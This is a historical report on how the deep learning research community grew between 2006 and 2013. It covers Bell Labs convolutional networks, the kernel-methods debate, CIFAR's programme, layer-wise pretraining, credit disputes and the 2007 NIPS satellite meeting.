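# The growth of the deep learning research community, 2006 to 2013

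## Neural network research before 2006: the methods, the meetings and the doubts

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning, the study of programs that learn from examples rather than follow hand-written rules. Researchers in the field train neural networks with several layers, in which later layers build on features that earlier layers compute. Between 2006 and 2013, deep learning grew from the interest of a few university groups into a field with its own workshops and conference, and with laboratories inside the largest technology companies. Much of that history comes from participants' accounts given years later, so documents from the time are useful.

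Neural network research was already decades old by 2006. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020), in *Deep Learning in Science*, follow a common division of it into three waves: cybernetics from the 1940s to the 1960s, connectionism in the 1980s and 1990s, and deep learning from about 2006. In the years just before 2006, most machine learning researchers had turned to other methods, largely for defensible reasons.

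### Networks, layers and backpropagation

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its basic element, the unit, loosely resembles a nerve cell. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Units are arranged in layers. In a network for reading handwritten digits, the input layer holds the grey levels of the pixels and the output layer holds ten numbers, one for each digit. The digit with the largest number is the network's answer. Any layer between these two is called a hidden layer, and training, rather than the designer, determines what its units respond to.

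Training starts from small random weights. The researcher feeds in a picture of a 7, compares the ten outputs with the correct answer and computes an error. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that would reduce the error, and the process repeats over many thousands of pictures. A weight near the input affects the output by many routes at once, which makes its effect on the error hard to compute. Backpropagation first computes how the error depends on the last layer, then uses that result to do the same for the layer before, and so on, so that one backward pass covers every weight in the network. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams brought the method to wide notice with a 1986 article in *Nature*, according to *Between the Booms*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, though other researchers had worked on it independently.

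A convolutional network is a neural network, used mostly for images, whose early layers apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) describes a compact one. Its input is a 29 by 29 pixel image. Five grids of 5 by 5 weights slide across the image two pixels at a time, and each produces a 13 by 13 map of where its feature occurs. After training, these features look like detectors of edges, ink or crossing lines. The next layer combines them into 50 features that are more complex and mapped more coarsely. A layer of 100 hidden units combines those, and ten output units give the answer.

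Because the weights are shared, the five grids contain only 125 in total, whereas separate connections from every pixel to all 845 units in that layer would need about 710,000. Sharing also builds in the fact that neighbouring pixels belong together. An ordinary network does not have this built in, so, as Simard and colleagues point out, one could shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way, retrain the network and get identical results.

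### The work at Bell Labs

In *Bell Labs and the 'neural' network, 1986–1996*, Law traces much of the early work on convolutional networks to the Adaptive Systems Research Department of AT&T Bell Laboratories in Holmdel, New Jersey. Richard Howard and Lawrence Jackel founded the department in 1984, soon after AT&T agreed to give up its regional telephone companies. One AT&T executive later recalled that the break-up pushed the laboratories away from fundamental research and towards products. The department chose to work on handwritten ZIP codes, for which the US Postal Service could supply thousands of real examples.

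In *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, Denker, Gardner and colleagues described a system that combined neural network methods with classical techniques and could reject a digit as unreadable. Law gives the system's error rate as 6%; the group estimated that people's was 2.5%. Yann LeCun, who joined the group in 1988, applied backpropagation to the problem and reached an error rate of 5%. An updated network in 1990 reached 3.4% on a database of 9,298 digits from the post office in Buffalo, New York. The group also designed its own chips, one of which could process a thousand characters a second.

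These percentages are for individual digits that someone had already cut out of the address and cleaned up. In 1993 a Bell Labs researcher told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the working system could read about three-quarters of the handwritten ZIP codes it received, and that people sorted the rest. Law argues that published error rates hid this sorting work and the work of the contractors who separated the digits. That seems right, and it is a useful caution about benchmark figures in general. Still, NCR built the technology into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996, as Communications of the ACM recounts.

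Universities were part of this work too. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) wrote what became the standard paper on convolutional networks. Yoshua Bengio was at the University of Montreal, and the other three authors worked at AT&T Labs. The hiring that began around 2011 was much larger, but by then companies had been doing neural network research with academic co-authors, and publishing it openly, for more than twenty years.

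### Why most researchers preferred kernel methods

The support vector machine, the method that displaced neural networks, was invented in the same department. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, recalls comparing neural networks with kernel methods in Paris in 1989, then joining Jackel's group, where LeCun, Bengio, Léon Bottou, Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik also worked. Guyon dates the invention to 1991, when a colleague decided to implement one of Vapnik's algorithms.

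A support vector machine separates two classes of examples by the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side. The examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors, fix its position. Many real problems have no flat boundary, and here the kernel comes in. A kernel is a function K that measures how similar two examples are. Using it has the same effect as moving the data into a space of many more dimensions, where a flat boundary may exist, but Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, stress that one never has to compute anything in that larger space. To classify a new example z, the machine takes the sign of

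f(z) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, z) + b

where the xᵢ are training examples, yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to class, b is a constant, and training finds the αᵢ, which are zero for everything except the support vectors. In effect the machine compares the new example with stored ones and takes a weighted vote.

Finding the αᵢ is a convex problem, meaning that the error surface has a single bowl and every downhill path leads to the same lowest level. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Training Support Vector Machines*, Campbell (2000) listed the benefits for users: no false minima, a unique solution, few settings to adjust and no need to find the right architecture by trial and error. The supporting theory included limits, independent of the number of dimensions, on the error to expect on new data. Hofmann and colleagues credit the "stronger mathematical slant" of kernel methods with attracting statisticians and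 mathematicians.

Neural networks offer none of these guarantees, as a very small example shows. LeCun (2007), in *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, used a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, whose task is to return inputs of 0.5 and −0.5 unchanged. If the hidden unit applies the S-shaped curve tanh and the output unit only multiplies by its weight, weights of 1 and 1.08 give almost exactly the right outputs. So do −1 and −1.08, because the two minus signs cancel. Halfway between these solutions both weights are zero, so the output is always zero and the error is large. The error therefore has two low points with a rise between them, which a single bowl cannot have. In a network with thousands of weights, nobody could prove that training had not stopped at a poor solution.

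According to *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007), the vast majority of neural network research had kept to a single hidden layer because networks with more than two or three layers were so hard to train. The paper names convolutional networks as a notable exception.

Simard and colleagues report that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, pointed out that having "neural networks" in a paper's title correlated negatively with acceptance, while support vector machines, Bayesian networks and variational methods correlated positively. This is a second-hand report by researchers who thought neural networks underrated, and the correlation could reflect prejudice among reviewers, a real decline in the quality of submissions, or both. But it is consistent with other evidence that opinion had turned against neural networks. Simard and colleagues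 attributed this partly to a belief that training a network required "arcane black magic", which they set out to dispel in their paper.

The gap in test results between neural networks and support vector machines was smaller than the gap in their popularity. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, LeCun listed a plain support vector machine at 1.4% error and an ordinary network with one hidden layer at 1.6%. Simard and colleagues reached 0.4% with a convolutional network, the best result they knew of, after adding elastically distorted copies of the digits to the training set. Their table also listed a support vector machine that reached 0.6% using distorted images, so someone who only wanted to read digits could reasonably have chosen a support vector machine for its guarantees.

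The gap was wider on harder images. On pictures of objects in shifted positions against cluttered backgrounds, LeCun reported 43.3% error for a support vector machine and 7.8% for a convolutional network. LeCun advocated convolutional networks and chose this comparison, and his site distributed the data set, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to bias alone. In his slides, he accused the NIPS community of suffering from "an acute convexivitis epidemic".

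Bengio and LeCun also had a theoretical argument. Kernel machines can approximate any function, as their defenders said, but the theorems leave open how many stored examples this takes. The slides illustrate the point with parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. For 20 bits, a layered circuit needs 19 simple gates, while a two-layer circuit that lists the acceptable patterns needs a gate for each of 524,288 patterns. This proves that depth greatly reduces the number of gates needed for some functions, but whether recognising a face or a word is such a function was still a question for experiment in 2007.

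Some of the doubt about convexity came from people working on support vector machines. In *Trading Convexity for Scalability* (2006), Collobert, Sinz and colleagues at NEC Labs, a company laboratory in Princeton, acknowledged that researchers often saw convex methods as "highly desirable", then showed that giving up convexity could make support vector machines faster. The paper won a best paper award at ICML, a leading conference in the field.

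### Conferences, workshops and who decides

Machine learning researchers publish their main results at conferences, where a paper has roughly the standing of a journal article in other sciences. The two most important to this report are NIPS, the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NeurIPS since 2018), and ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning. Programme chairs, who change from year to year, recruit area chairs and reviewers. The reviewers score the papers, the area chairs weigh the reviews, and the programme chairs make the final selection, rejecting most submissions.

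For a workshop, by contrast, a few researchers propose a subject to the conference's workshop chairs. If the chairs agree, those researchers choose the speakers and review any papers lightly. Researchers with a new subject therefore have to persuade only a handful of people that it deserves a day, which is much easier than persuading, paper by paper, reviewers who mostly work on something else. Workshops were also less formal. *Back from NIPS 2006* (Corfield, 2006) describes the main conference in Vancouver and then the workshops at the ski resort of Whistler, with skiing between the sessions. The organisers of one workshop asked for talks that would start a discussion, so that the day would not become a miniature conference.

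NIPS began as a small meeting about neural networks. Fesenmaier's *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference* traces it to a workshop on John Hopfield's new network model, which Yaser Abu-Mostafa organised at Caltech in 1982 for 75 people. A 1986 meeting in Santa Barbara, co-hosted by Bell Labs, drew about 150, and around 600 came to the first NIPS in Denver in November 1987. Abu-Mostafa chaired the programme and made it selective from the start. In Caltech's *The first NIPS (now NeurIPS)*, he recalls trying to reject a paper by one of the organisers and being overruled, the only time that happened. Both accounts depend on one founder's memory, but the outline is plausible. It makes the acceptance figures of 2000 more striking, because the term in disfavour was the one the conference had started from.

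Researchers also met each year at Snowbird, a ski resort in Utah, for a workshop on learning that stayed small and was open by invitation only. The organisers decided what participants could present, and what reviewers at the larger conferences favoured at the time had very little effect. ICLR, which deep learning researchers founded in 2013, succeeded the workshop.

### Who was still working on neural networks

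Around 2004, the groups most important to the later growth of deep learning were Hinton's at the University of Toronto, Bengio's at the University of Montreal and LeCun's at New York University. A column in Communications of the ACM adds Jürgen Schmidhuber's group at the research institute IDSIA in Lugano, Switzerland, which popular accounts centred on North America tend to overlook. The column describes neural networks as marginal until the 2010s. That is a fair description of their academic standing but fits industrial use less well, since Simard and colleagues were at Microsoft and had fax recognition and handwriting on the Tablet PC in mind.

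A post by Corfield from 13 December 2006, the week after NIPS, gives a good idea of how all this looked from outside those groups. Corfield worked in Tübingen, Germany, mostly among people who used kernel methods. "It looked as though neural networks had had their day", Corfield wrote, before mentioning that interest had recently revived after the discovery of a new way to train deep networks. Bengio had described the method at the meeting, and it rested on papers from that year. The revival gets one sentence, and most of the rest of the post is about workshops on other subjects. Corfield admitted to knowing little about neural networks, so the post is better evidence of what kernel researchers assumed than of which method was better.

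## The CIFAR programme and the papers of 2006

The training method that Corfield mentioned in passing in December 2006 came from a small group of researchers. They had been meeting for about two years with funding from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit organisation that pays scientists at different universities to work on a shared subject.

### How the programme began

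In 2004, Hinton, Bengio, the computer vision researcher David Fleet and others proposed the programme, called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. They wanted to draw on many disciplines to understand how the brain learns and interprets what the eyes see, and then to build machines "capable of learning in ways similar to humans" (quoted in Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). CIFAR first renewed the programme in 2008. Hinton directed it until 2013, according to CIFAR's biographical page *Geoffrey Hinton*.

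The programme's stated aim and membership both extended well beyond deep networks. The early members Sandusky names include Bengio, LeCun, Fleet, Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey, Nando de Freitas, Andrew Ng, Max Welling and Sebastian Seung. Sandusky was writing for CIFAR's website on the day of Hinton's Nobel Prize, and gives the later distinctions of most of the international members. The list omits vision scientists such as Bruno Olshausen and Hugh Wilson, who taught at the programme's 2007 summer school. It probably makes the early programme look more like a deep learning group than it was.

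Published figures for the budget range from $2.5 million over five years to about $10 million over ten. The lower figure, from *‘Future leaders’* (Hemmadi, 2024), an article in the Canadian business publication The Logic, is the better guide to the early years because it refers specifically to the 2004 award. It is also plausible given CIFAR's overall funding. The Government of Canada allocated $25 million over five years to the whole of CIFAR in its 2007 budget, and CIFAR had other donors and several other programmes to support. The higher figure may include money added at renewal.

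On that figure the programme cost $500,000 a year. About 15 people had attended the Vancouver meeting where the group made its case to CIFAR. Split equally among that many people, the money would come to about $33,000 each per year before travel costs, perhaps enough to support one graduate student.

### Meetings and the summer school

According to an evaluation by the federal department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2017), members of a CIFAR programme stay at their own universities, and CIFAR gives them some research money, arranges two or three meetings a year and helps to fund risky joint projects. A programme lasts at least five years, and outside researchers review it before any renewal. Mann (2019), in *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*, adds that members present unfinished work at the meetings for criticism. Both accounts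 date from more than a decade after 2004, so details may have changed, but Hemmadi also describes the original award as money to support and connect researchers.

The meetings could matter more than the grants. A grant paid for a student or a computer in one laboratory, and members could get that kind of money elsewhere. Informed criticism was harder to find, and a researcher whose deep network would not train had few people to ask. At a CIFAR meeting, that researcher could describe the failure to others who had tried the same thing, months before there was anything to publish, and would see them again within the year.

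Members say something similar. In a survey of CIFAR fellows cited in the federal evaluation, 94% named the quality of interactions at meetings among the main influences on changes in their research direction. The survey covered all CIFAR programmes around 2015, and the respondents were receiving CIFAR's support, so the result shows only that the explanation is reasonable. The evaluators also warned that it is hard to credit results to CIFAR, because most of the projects had other funders too.

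The programme held its first summer school in July 2005 and selected the 28 participants by competition. Sandusky says Hinton modelled it on an earlier summer school for neural network researchers. Graham Taylor, who was then starting a doctorate at Toronto, told Hemmadi that it met in a windowless room in a 1960s building. Lecturers gave tutorials in the mornings, students presented their research, and on some afternoons everyone wrote code to try out the models. Ruslan Salakhutdinov, another Toronto student, described the gathering as "Geoff Hinton's buddies coming together". Taylor also remembered watching one of Bengio's students demonstrate a solution to a problem Taylor had been working on for months.

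These memories were recounted almost twenty years later, but CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007), the programme for that August, fits them well. James Bergstra of Montreal and Ilya Sutskever of Toronto gave consecutive talks on applying the same new model to sequences. The programme also confirms that the subject was still broad. Three of the five tutors lectured on vision and perception. Only five of the 21 shorter talks had deep networks or their main building block in the title, and others covered off-road robots, house prices and the visual cortex of macaques.

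### Training one layer at a time

*A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) introduced the method that gave the group a common subject. The paper described a network that learns both to generate and to recognise images of digits. The network's hidden units represent possible causes of an image. Learning requires working out which causes were active for a given image, which is difficult because different causes can explain the same one.

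"A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets" gives the example of a house that suddenly jumps. An earthquake could have caused this, or a truck hitting the house. Both are rare and independent of each other, but once we know that the house jumped, learning that there was an earthquake makes a truck a much less likely explanation. Observing the jump therefore creates a strong link between the two causes. In a layer of 500 hidden units, any unit can be linked to any other in this way, and there are far too many combinations to check.

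Hinton and colleagues built their network from a simpler component, the restricted Boltzmann machine, in which this problem does not arise. It has one layer of visible units, which hold the image, and one layer of hidden units. Connections run in both directions between the layers, and there are none within a layer. For a given image v, hidden unit j switches on with probability

p(hⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−bⱼ − Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ))

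where wᵢⱼ is the weight between pixel i and hidden unit j, and bⱼ is a constant. Nothing in the formula depends on the other hidden units, so the program can compute them all at once.

To train the machine, the program takes a real digit, sets the hidden units at random according to these probabilities, and runs the connections backwards to reconstruct the digit. It then computes the hidden units again from the reconstruction. Each weight changes in proportion to

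⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ for the data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ for the reconstruction

where the brackets mean an average over examples. The weight goes up if the pixel and the hidden unit are on together more often for real digits than for reconstructions, and goes down in the opposite case. At no point does the program need to know which digit it is looking at. Hinton had published this procedure, called contrastive divergence, in 2002, but applied directly to a network of many layers it failed.

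The advance in 2006 was to stack the machines. After training the first one on the pixels, the researchers froze its weights and passed every digit through it. They trained a second machine on the resulting patterns of hidden activity and a third on the output of the second. The finished network had an input layer of 784 pixels, two layers of 500 units and a top layer of 2,000. Training did use the correct answers at the top, where ten label units, one for each digit, joined the network.

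There was also a mathematical reason to expect each new layer to help. If Q(h|v) is the network's estimate of which hidden pattern h goes with image v, then

log p(v) ≥ Σ Q(h|v) [log p(h) + log p(v|h)] − Σ Q(h|v) log Q(h|v)

with both sums over all hidden patterns. The left side measures how well the network models the image. Once the first layer is frozen, the only term on the right that can still change is log p(h), the probability that the upper layers give to the hidden patterns. Training the upper layers on those patterns therefore raises the right-hand side, which at the moment of freezing equals the left. The model of the data can then never become worse than it was at that point. Hinton and colleagues were open about the limits of this proof. It assumes an exact form of learning that is too slow to use, and contrastive divergence "voids the guarantee".

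Each layer took a few hours to train, and after this stage the network misclassified 2.49% of the test digits. The second stage, fine-tuning, adjusted all the layers together and reduced the error to 1.25%. The whole process took about a week.

The deep belief network's error rate of 1.25% compares with 1.4% for a support vector machine and about 1.5% for the best ordinary networks, on a version of the task in which programs are not told which pixels are neighbours. It made 125 mistakes on the test images, 15 fewer than the support vector machine. When the researchers trained their network for another six weeks, its error rate varied between 1.12% and 1.31%, a range of 19 images. A lead of 15 is therefore too small to show that deep belief networks were better at reading digits. Programs that used the layout of the image and extra distorted copies already had much lower error rates, such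 as 0.4% for Simard's convolutional network.

The result mattered because a network with three hidden layers had trained successfully at all without the special structure of a convolutional network. In *Deep Architectures for Baby AI*, Bengio (2007) told the summer school that until 2006 nobody had known how to make such a network do better than a shallow one.

### What the Montreal and New York groups added

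Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues (2006) first issued *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* as a technical report on 21 August, weeks after the Toronto paper appeared in the journal *Neural Computation*, and presented the work at NIPS on 5 December. This speed suggests that they knew about the method before it was published, as do the slides for their NIPS talk, which thank both LeCun and Hinton. The first page of the Toronto paper carries the note "Communicated by Yann Le Cun", which means that LeCun had a part in its review. These connections are good evidence of a close circle, and a reason to be careful about treating its members' approval of one another's work as independent.

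The Montreal group wanted to know which part of the recipe mattered. They trained networks with three to five hidden layers on the MNIST digits, starting from different initial weights. In place of the restricted Boltzmann machine they also tried the autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its own input through a hidden layer. In a further variant, each new layer learned to predict the labels straight away. They then repeated the comparison with only 20 units in the last hidden layer. Bengio showed the results at the 2007 school:

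| Network | Test error, wide last layer | Training error, 20-unit last layer | Test error, 20-unit last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, pre-trained with Boltzmann machines | 1.2% | 0.008% | 1.5% |
| Deep, pre-trained with autoencoders | 1.4% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Deep, pre-trained on labels | 2.0% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Deep, no pre-training | 2.4% | 0.59% | 2.2% |
| Shallow, no pre-training | 1.9% | 3.6% | 5.0% |

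With a wide last layer, the deep network without pre-training did worse than the shallow one, as most researchers would have expected. After pre-training on unlabelled images, the deep network did better than the shallow one. Autoencoders worked nearly as well as the Boltzmann machines Hinton had used, so the benefit did not depend on those machines or on the theory behind them.

In the first experiment every network fitted the training digits almost perfectly, which made it hard to argue that deep networks were difficult to train. Bengio explained that a wide last layer can fit the training digits even when the layers below pass it poor features. With only 20 units, the last layer could not do this, and the training error of the deep network without pre-training rose to 0.59%, while that of the pre-trained networks stayed close to zero. This showed that the lower layers had been learning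 badly without pre-training.

This established unsupervised pre-training as a general technique, in which the initial weights are set layer by layer on unlabelled data and the whole network is then trained on labels with backpropagation. This final stage was simpler than the fine-tuning in the Toronto paper, which had kept the network generative throughout.

Deep networks did not always win, even in their advocates' own tests. Bengio's slides compare a three-layer deep belief network with a support vector machine using a Gaussian kernel on eight harder tasks, most of them altered versions of the digits. The deep network did better on five of the eight. Its error was far lower on digits against a background of random noise, at 5.9% against 14.1%, but higher on rotated digits, at 12.9% against 10.5%. In 2007 these results would have given a kernel researcher reason to be interested, but no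 strong reason to switch methods.

At the same NIPS meeting in 2006, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and others in LeCun's group reported that pre-training helped convolutional networks too. Hinton summarised the result in a lecture slide titled *Unsupervised “pre-training” also helps for models that have more data*. With 600,000 extra distorted digits, backpropagation alone reached 0.49% error, and pre-training followed by backpropagation reached 0.39%, then the record. The improvement amounts to ten test images, and the margin over Simard's earlier result to about one. But pre-training had improved a network that already trained well without it, so it was not only a remedy for networks that otherwise failed.

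The name "deep learning" came into general use a little later than the method. Rina Dechter had used the phrase in 1986 for something unrelated to neural networks, and a few neural network researchers used it around 2000. In 2006 the Toronto group wrote of "deep belief nets" and the Montreal group of "deep networks". Titles at the 2007 school included "deep generative models" and "deep architectures", but none contained "deep learning". The organisers of a satellite meeting at NIPS that December put the phrase in their title. The name was convenient because it covered Boltzmann machines, autoencoders and convolutional networks alike and avoided the words "neural networks", which had been out of favour with reviewers.

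### Who deserves credit for the revival

By 2013 these researchers had a settled account of these events. In *Deep Learning of Representations*, Bengio (2013) wrote that a few research groups had "kick-started" the area in 2006, beginning with Hinton's, and called Hinton "the founder and leading researcher of deep learning". The four papers he cited for this came from the groups of Hinton, LeCun, Ng and Bengio himself. Sandusky lists all four researchers as early members of the CIFAR programme.

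Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group at IDSIA was outside the programme, has objected to this account for years. His best-known statement is a 2015 critique of LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's review of deep learning in *Nature*. He argued that the three cited one another generously and left out the people who had done the work first. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa trained networks with several layers in Ukraine in the 1960s. Seppo Linnainmaa published the procedure at the core of backpropagation in 1970, and Kunihiko Fukushima designed a convolutional network in 1979. Schmidhuber pre-trained a stack of networks without labels in the early 1990s. His networks processed sequences and differed in detail from deep belief networks, but the idea of training one level without labels and passing its output to the next is recognisably similar.

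IDSIA also got results without the methods of 2006. In 2010 Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier, Luca Gambardella and Schmidhuber published *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition*. They used ordinary backpropagation from random initial weights, with no pre-training and no convolutional structure. Their best network had five hidden layers and about 12 million weights, seven times as many as the Toronto network. They trained it on graphics processors, which were designed for video games and carry out many simple calculations at once, and kept supplying newly distorted digits. The network reached 0.35% error on MNIST, slightly better than Ranzato's pre-trained network.

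The group then turned to convolutional networks on the same kind of hardware and began winning contests. At a 2011 competition on German traffic signs, its system classified 99.46% of the images correctly, against 98.84% for the average person tested. The closest rival team, Pierre Sermanet and LeCun, scored 98.31%. In 2012 the group won a contest to trace the membranes of nerve cells in microscope images and another to find dividing cells in breast cancer tissue. The traffic sign and nerve cell results came before the Toronto group's much better-known ImageNet win that autumn.

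These results seriously weaken any claim that the field owed its later success to pre-training, but they are weaker evidence that pre-training was useless in 2006. Cireşan and colleagues had an effectively unlimited supply of distorted examples and hardware fast enough to train on them, whereas the Toronto network needed a week on a single ordinary processor. Pre-training also clearly helped in Montreal's tests on the undistorted digits. Members of the CIFAR circle came to a similar view. Bengio acknowledged in 2013 that researchers could also train deep networks directly, given suitable initial weights.

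The replies to Schmidhuber have varied in quality. LeCun told *The New York Times* in 2016 that Schmidhuber was obsessed with recognition and claimed credit he did not deserve, which does not address the earlier papers. Hinton gave a more useful answer in a 2020 online exchange about backpropagation. He said that he had never claimed to have invented it, and that he and his co-authors had not cited earlier inventors in their 1986 paper because they did not know of them. He claimed that they had shown clearly that the method could learn interesting internal features, and that this had made it popular.

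Something like Hinton's answer seems right for 2006 as well. The CIFAR circle did more than IDSIA to change what other machine learning researchers worked on, although Schmidhuber has a good case on who had the ideas first, and IDSIA's contest record deserves a larger place than most histories give it. The circle's members published a method that others could copy, tested it in several laboratories within months, trained students in it every summer and presented it at the conference where kernel researchers would hear about it. Corfield had noticed their work by December 2006. IDSIA's main results on images came four years later. Faster hardware and larger data sets might still have brought deep networks back by about 2012 without any of this.

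Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. Schmidhuber objected to both decisions. The standard account had already shaped the candidates' reputations when the committees chose, so the prizes are not independent evidence for it and do not resolve the dispute.

CIFAR's own claims need similar caution, because its success with deep learning helps it raise money. In 2017 the Canadian government gave it $125 million to run a national AI strategy, and the federal evaluation that year credited its programme with "pioneering" deep learning. CIFAR's institutional history, *It's only impossible until it's not*, describes the convolutional network as a method "invented by CIFAR researcher Yann LeCun", although LeCun did that work at Bell Labs well over a decade before the programme existed.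 The same history puts Hinton in the first cohort of a programme launched in 1983, but Sandusky, also writing for CIFAR, says he joined in 1987, after moving to Canada. The claim that CIFAR backed this group when few other funders would is more believable. The sum was small, so the meetings and the summer school were probably a larger contribution than the money.

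## From a satellite meeting to yearly workshops at NIPS and ICML

The Deep Learning Satellite Meeting took place in Vancouver on Thursday 6 December 2007. The main NIPS conference had ended that morning, and the official workshops were to start in Whistler the next day. According to *Neuro-Thursday*, NIPS's web page about that Thursday's events, the meeting ran from 2:00 to 5:30 pm. Admission was free, participants registered separately from the conference, and a free bus took them to Whistler afterwards.

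The organisers' web page for a follow-up workshop at ICML (2009) dates the meeting to December 2007. Some later accounts place it in 2008, but 6 December fell on a Saturday that year.

The announcement was fairly modest. The organisers wrote that theory suggested a need for deep networks in vision and language, and that the new training algorithms had beaten the best earlier results "in certain areas". They listed what they did not know, including how to define deep learning formally, what makes a high-level representation a good one, and which problems deep learning suits. Hinton gave a 20-minute talk on how a brain might carry out backpropagation, a topic close to the original aims of the CIFAR programme.

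### Whether NIPS rejected the workshop

About eighteen years later, LeCun described the meeting to Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field. He said the group had proposed an official workshop, but the people in charge of workshops had refused it. The group then organised a "pirate workshop" with CIFAR's money.

Some evidence from the time supports this. John Langford, a machine learning researcher who was running one of the official workshops, announced the meeting on his blog under the title *NIPS workshops extended to 3 days*. The only reply came from a reader who hoped someone would explain why the organisers had turned down the deep learning proposal. One blog comment is weak evidence, but it matches the account of someone who would have known, so the refusal very probably happened.

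The reason for it is less clear. Langford explained that there were too many interesting workshops to fit into two days, and the length of the programme partly supports him. The organisers planned for 15 to 20 workshops, according to NIPS's overview of the meeting, *Twenty-First Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2007), and the final list has 19. However, six of the 19 ran for both days. The co-chairs could have made room for deep learning by cutting one of these to a single day, but they evidently preferred not to.

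Three co-chairs, Bob Williamson, Adrienne Fairhall and Charles Isbell, selected the workshops. Only Williamson was a kernel researcher, having worked on the theory of support vector machines. Fairhall was a neuroscientist, and Isbell worked in neither area. NIPS's *Call for Workshop Proposals* (2007) listed their criteria. The first was fit with the interests of NIPS attendees, as shown by earlier papers and workshops, which put subjects with few earlier papers at a disadvantage. But the co-chairs also wanted emerging trends and preferred controversial topics, and deep learning was a good example of both.

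Exclusion was also not unusual, even for a subject such as open-source software, to which nobody had a theoretical objection. According to *NIPS outcome and MLOSS Workshop* (2008), a post on the blog Marginally Interesting by a co-organiser of a workshop on open-source software, NIPS left that workshop out of its programme in 2005. Its supporters came to Vancouver a day early and held a satellite workshop, and NIPS accepted it the following year.

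"Pirate" is too strong a word for the satellite meeting, since NIPS advertised it on its own website. On the Monday of the same week, Hinton had also given a tutorial on deep belief networks, one of six on the conference's official program. Hostility to neural networks may have contributed to the co-chairs' decision, but none of this evidence shows that it did.

LeCun's statement that CIFAR paid is easy to believe, because arranging meetings was a large part of what CIFAR did for the programme, and the co-chairs had warned that NIPS could not pay speakers' travel costs even for official workshops. He also recalled that hundreds of people came. That may be an exaggeration, because the official workshop of 2010, which its organisers considered very successful, drew a little over 150. But the 2007 meeting may have drawn more people because it had almost no competition that afternoon, whereas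 an official workshop competed with about a dozen others.

### LeCun's case against convexity, and the reply to it

The next day LeCun spoke in Whistler at an official workshop on efficient machine learning. Its organisers included Corinna Cortes, who had helped to develop the support vector machine at Bell Labs. In his talk, *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, LeCun argued that NIPS researchers gave up too much by choosing methods for their guarantee that training would find the best solution.

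For many kernel methods, training time grows with the square or the cube of the number of examples, so ten times as much data takes a hundred or a thousand times as long. Neural network researchers used stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example or small group of examples instead of going through the whole data set first. LeCun conceded that its theoretical properties were "horrible". It is slow to reach the exact lowest point of the error, but it quickly reaches weights that do well on test data, which is what users care about. He added that much of the standard advice on optimisation was useless for large networks. For example, a method that stores one number for every pair of weights is practical for a hundred weights, but for a million weights it needs a trillion numbers.

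He also addressed the worry that training would stop at a poor solution. He said the training error of a large network has many low points, but many of them are equally good, and in practice training gave very consistent results. Poor solutions were mainly a problem for networks only just big enough for the task. He advised making the network much larger than necessary and then restraining its weights so that it did not just memorise the examples. He said researchers had learned this from support vector machines.

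One of LeCun's slides had the title "Only Yann can do it", followed by "NOT!", and gave the example of Mike O'Neill, who had published a working convolutional network on a website for programmers. Another slide, adapted from Hinton, sorted researchers by attitude. LeCun described those who engineered a separate solution for each task as defeatist, those who relied on the power of kernel machines as in denial, and his own side as optimistic.

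This was a provocative way for LeCun to address people he hoped to convert, but they had a chance to answer. He reached his last slide 41 minutes into the 59-minute recording listed in VideoLectures' *NIPS Workshop on Efficient Machine Learning, Whistler 2007* (2007).

A kernel researcher in the room could have made a good case for kernel methods. Two laboratories that train the same support vector machine on the same data get the same answer, so a published result is evidence about the method. A neural network's result in 2007 also depended on its random starting weights, the size of the training steps and the experience of whoever ran it. When a network failed, it was hard to know whether the method was wrong for the problem or the researcher had trained it badly. One programmer's success with digits did not remove that difficulty. In addition, theoretical limits on error are most valuable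 when there is too little data to test a method thoroughly, as was common in biology and medicine.

This researcher could also have cited LeCun's own results. On MNIST, the support vector machine did better than every other method with no built-in knowledge of images except a network that Hinton had pre-trained, which had an error of 0.95%. Convolutional networks did much better on the cluttered objects, but they had the layout of images built in, while the support vector machine in that test worked from raw pixels. The comparison therefore tested prior knowledge about images at least as much as it tested convexity.

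LeCun also reported that replacing the last layer of the convolutional network with a support vector machine, trained on the features below it, cut the error on cluttered objects from 7.8% to 5.9%. He presented this as proof that the learned features were what mattered, which seems right. But someone could equally conclude that it was best to keep the convex classifier and look for better features, and computer vision researchers were already designing features by hand.

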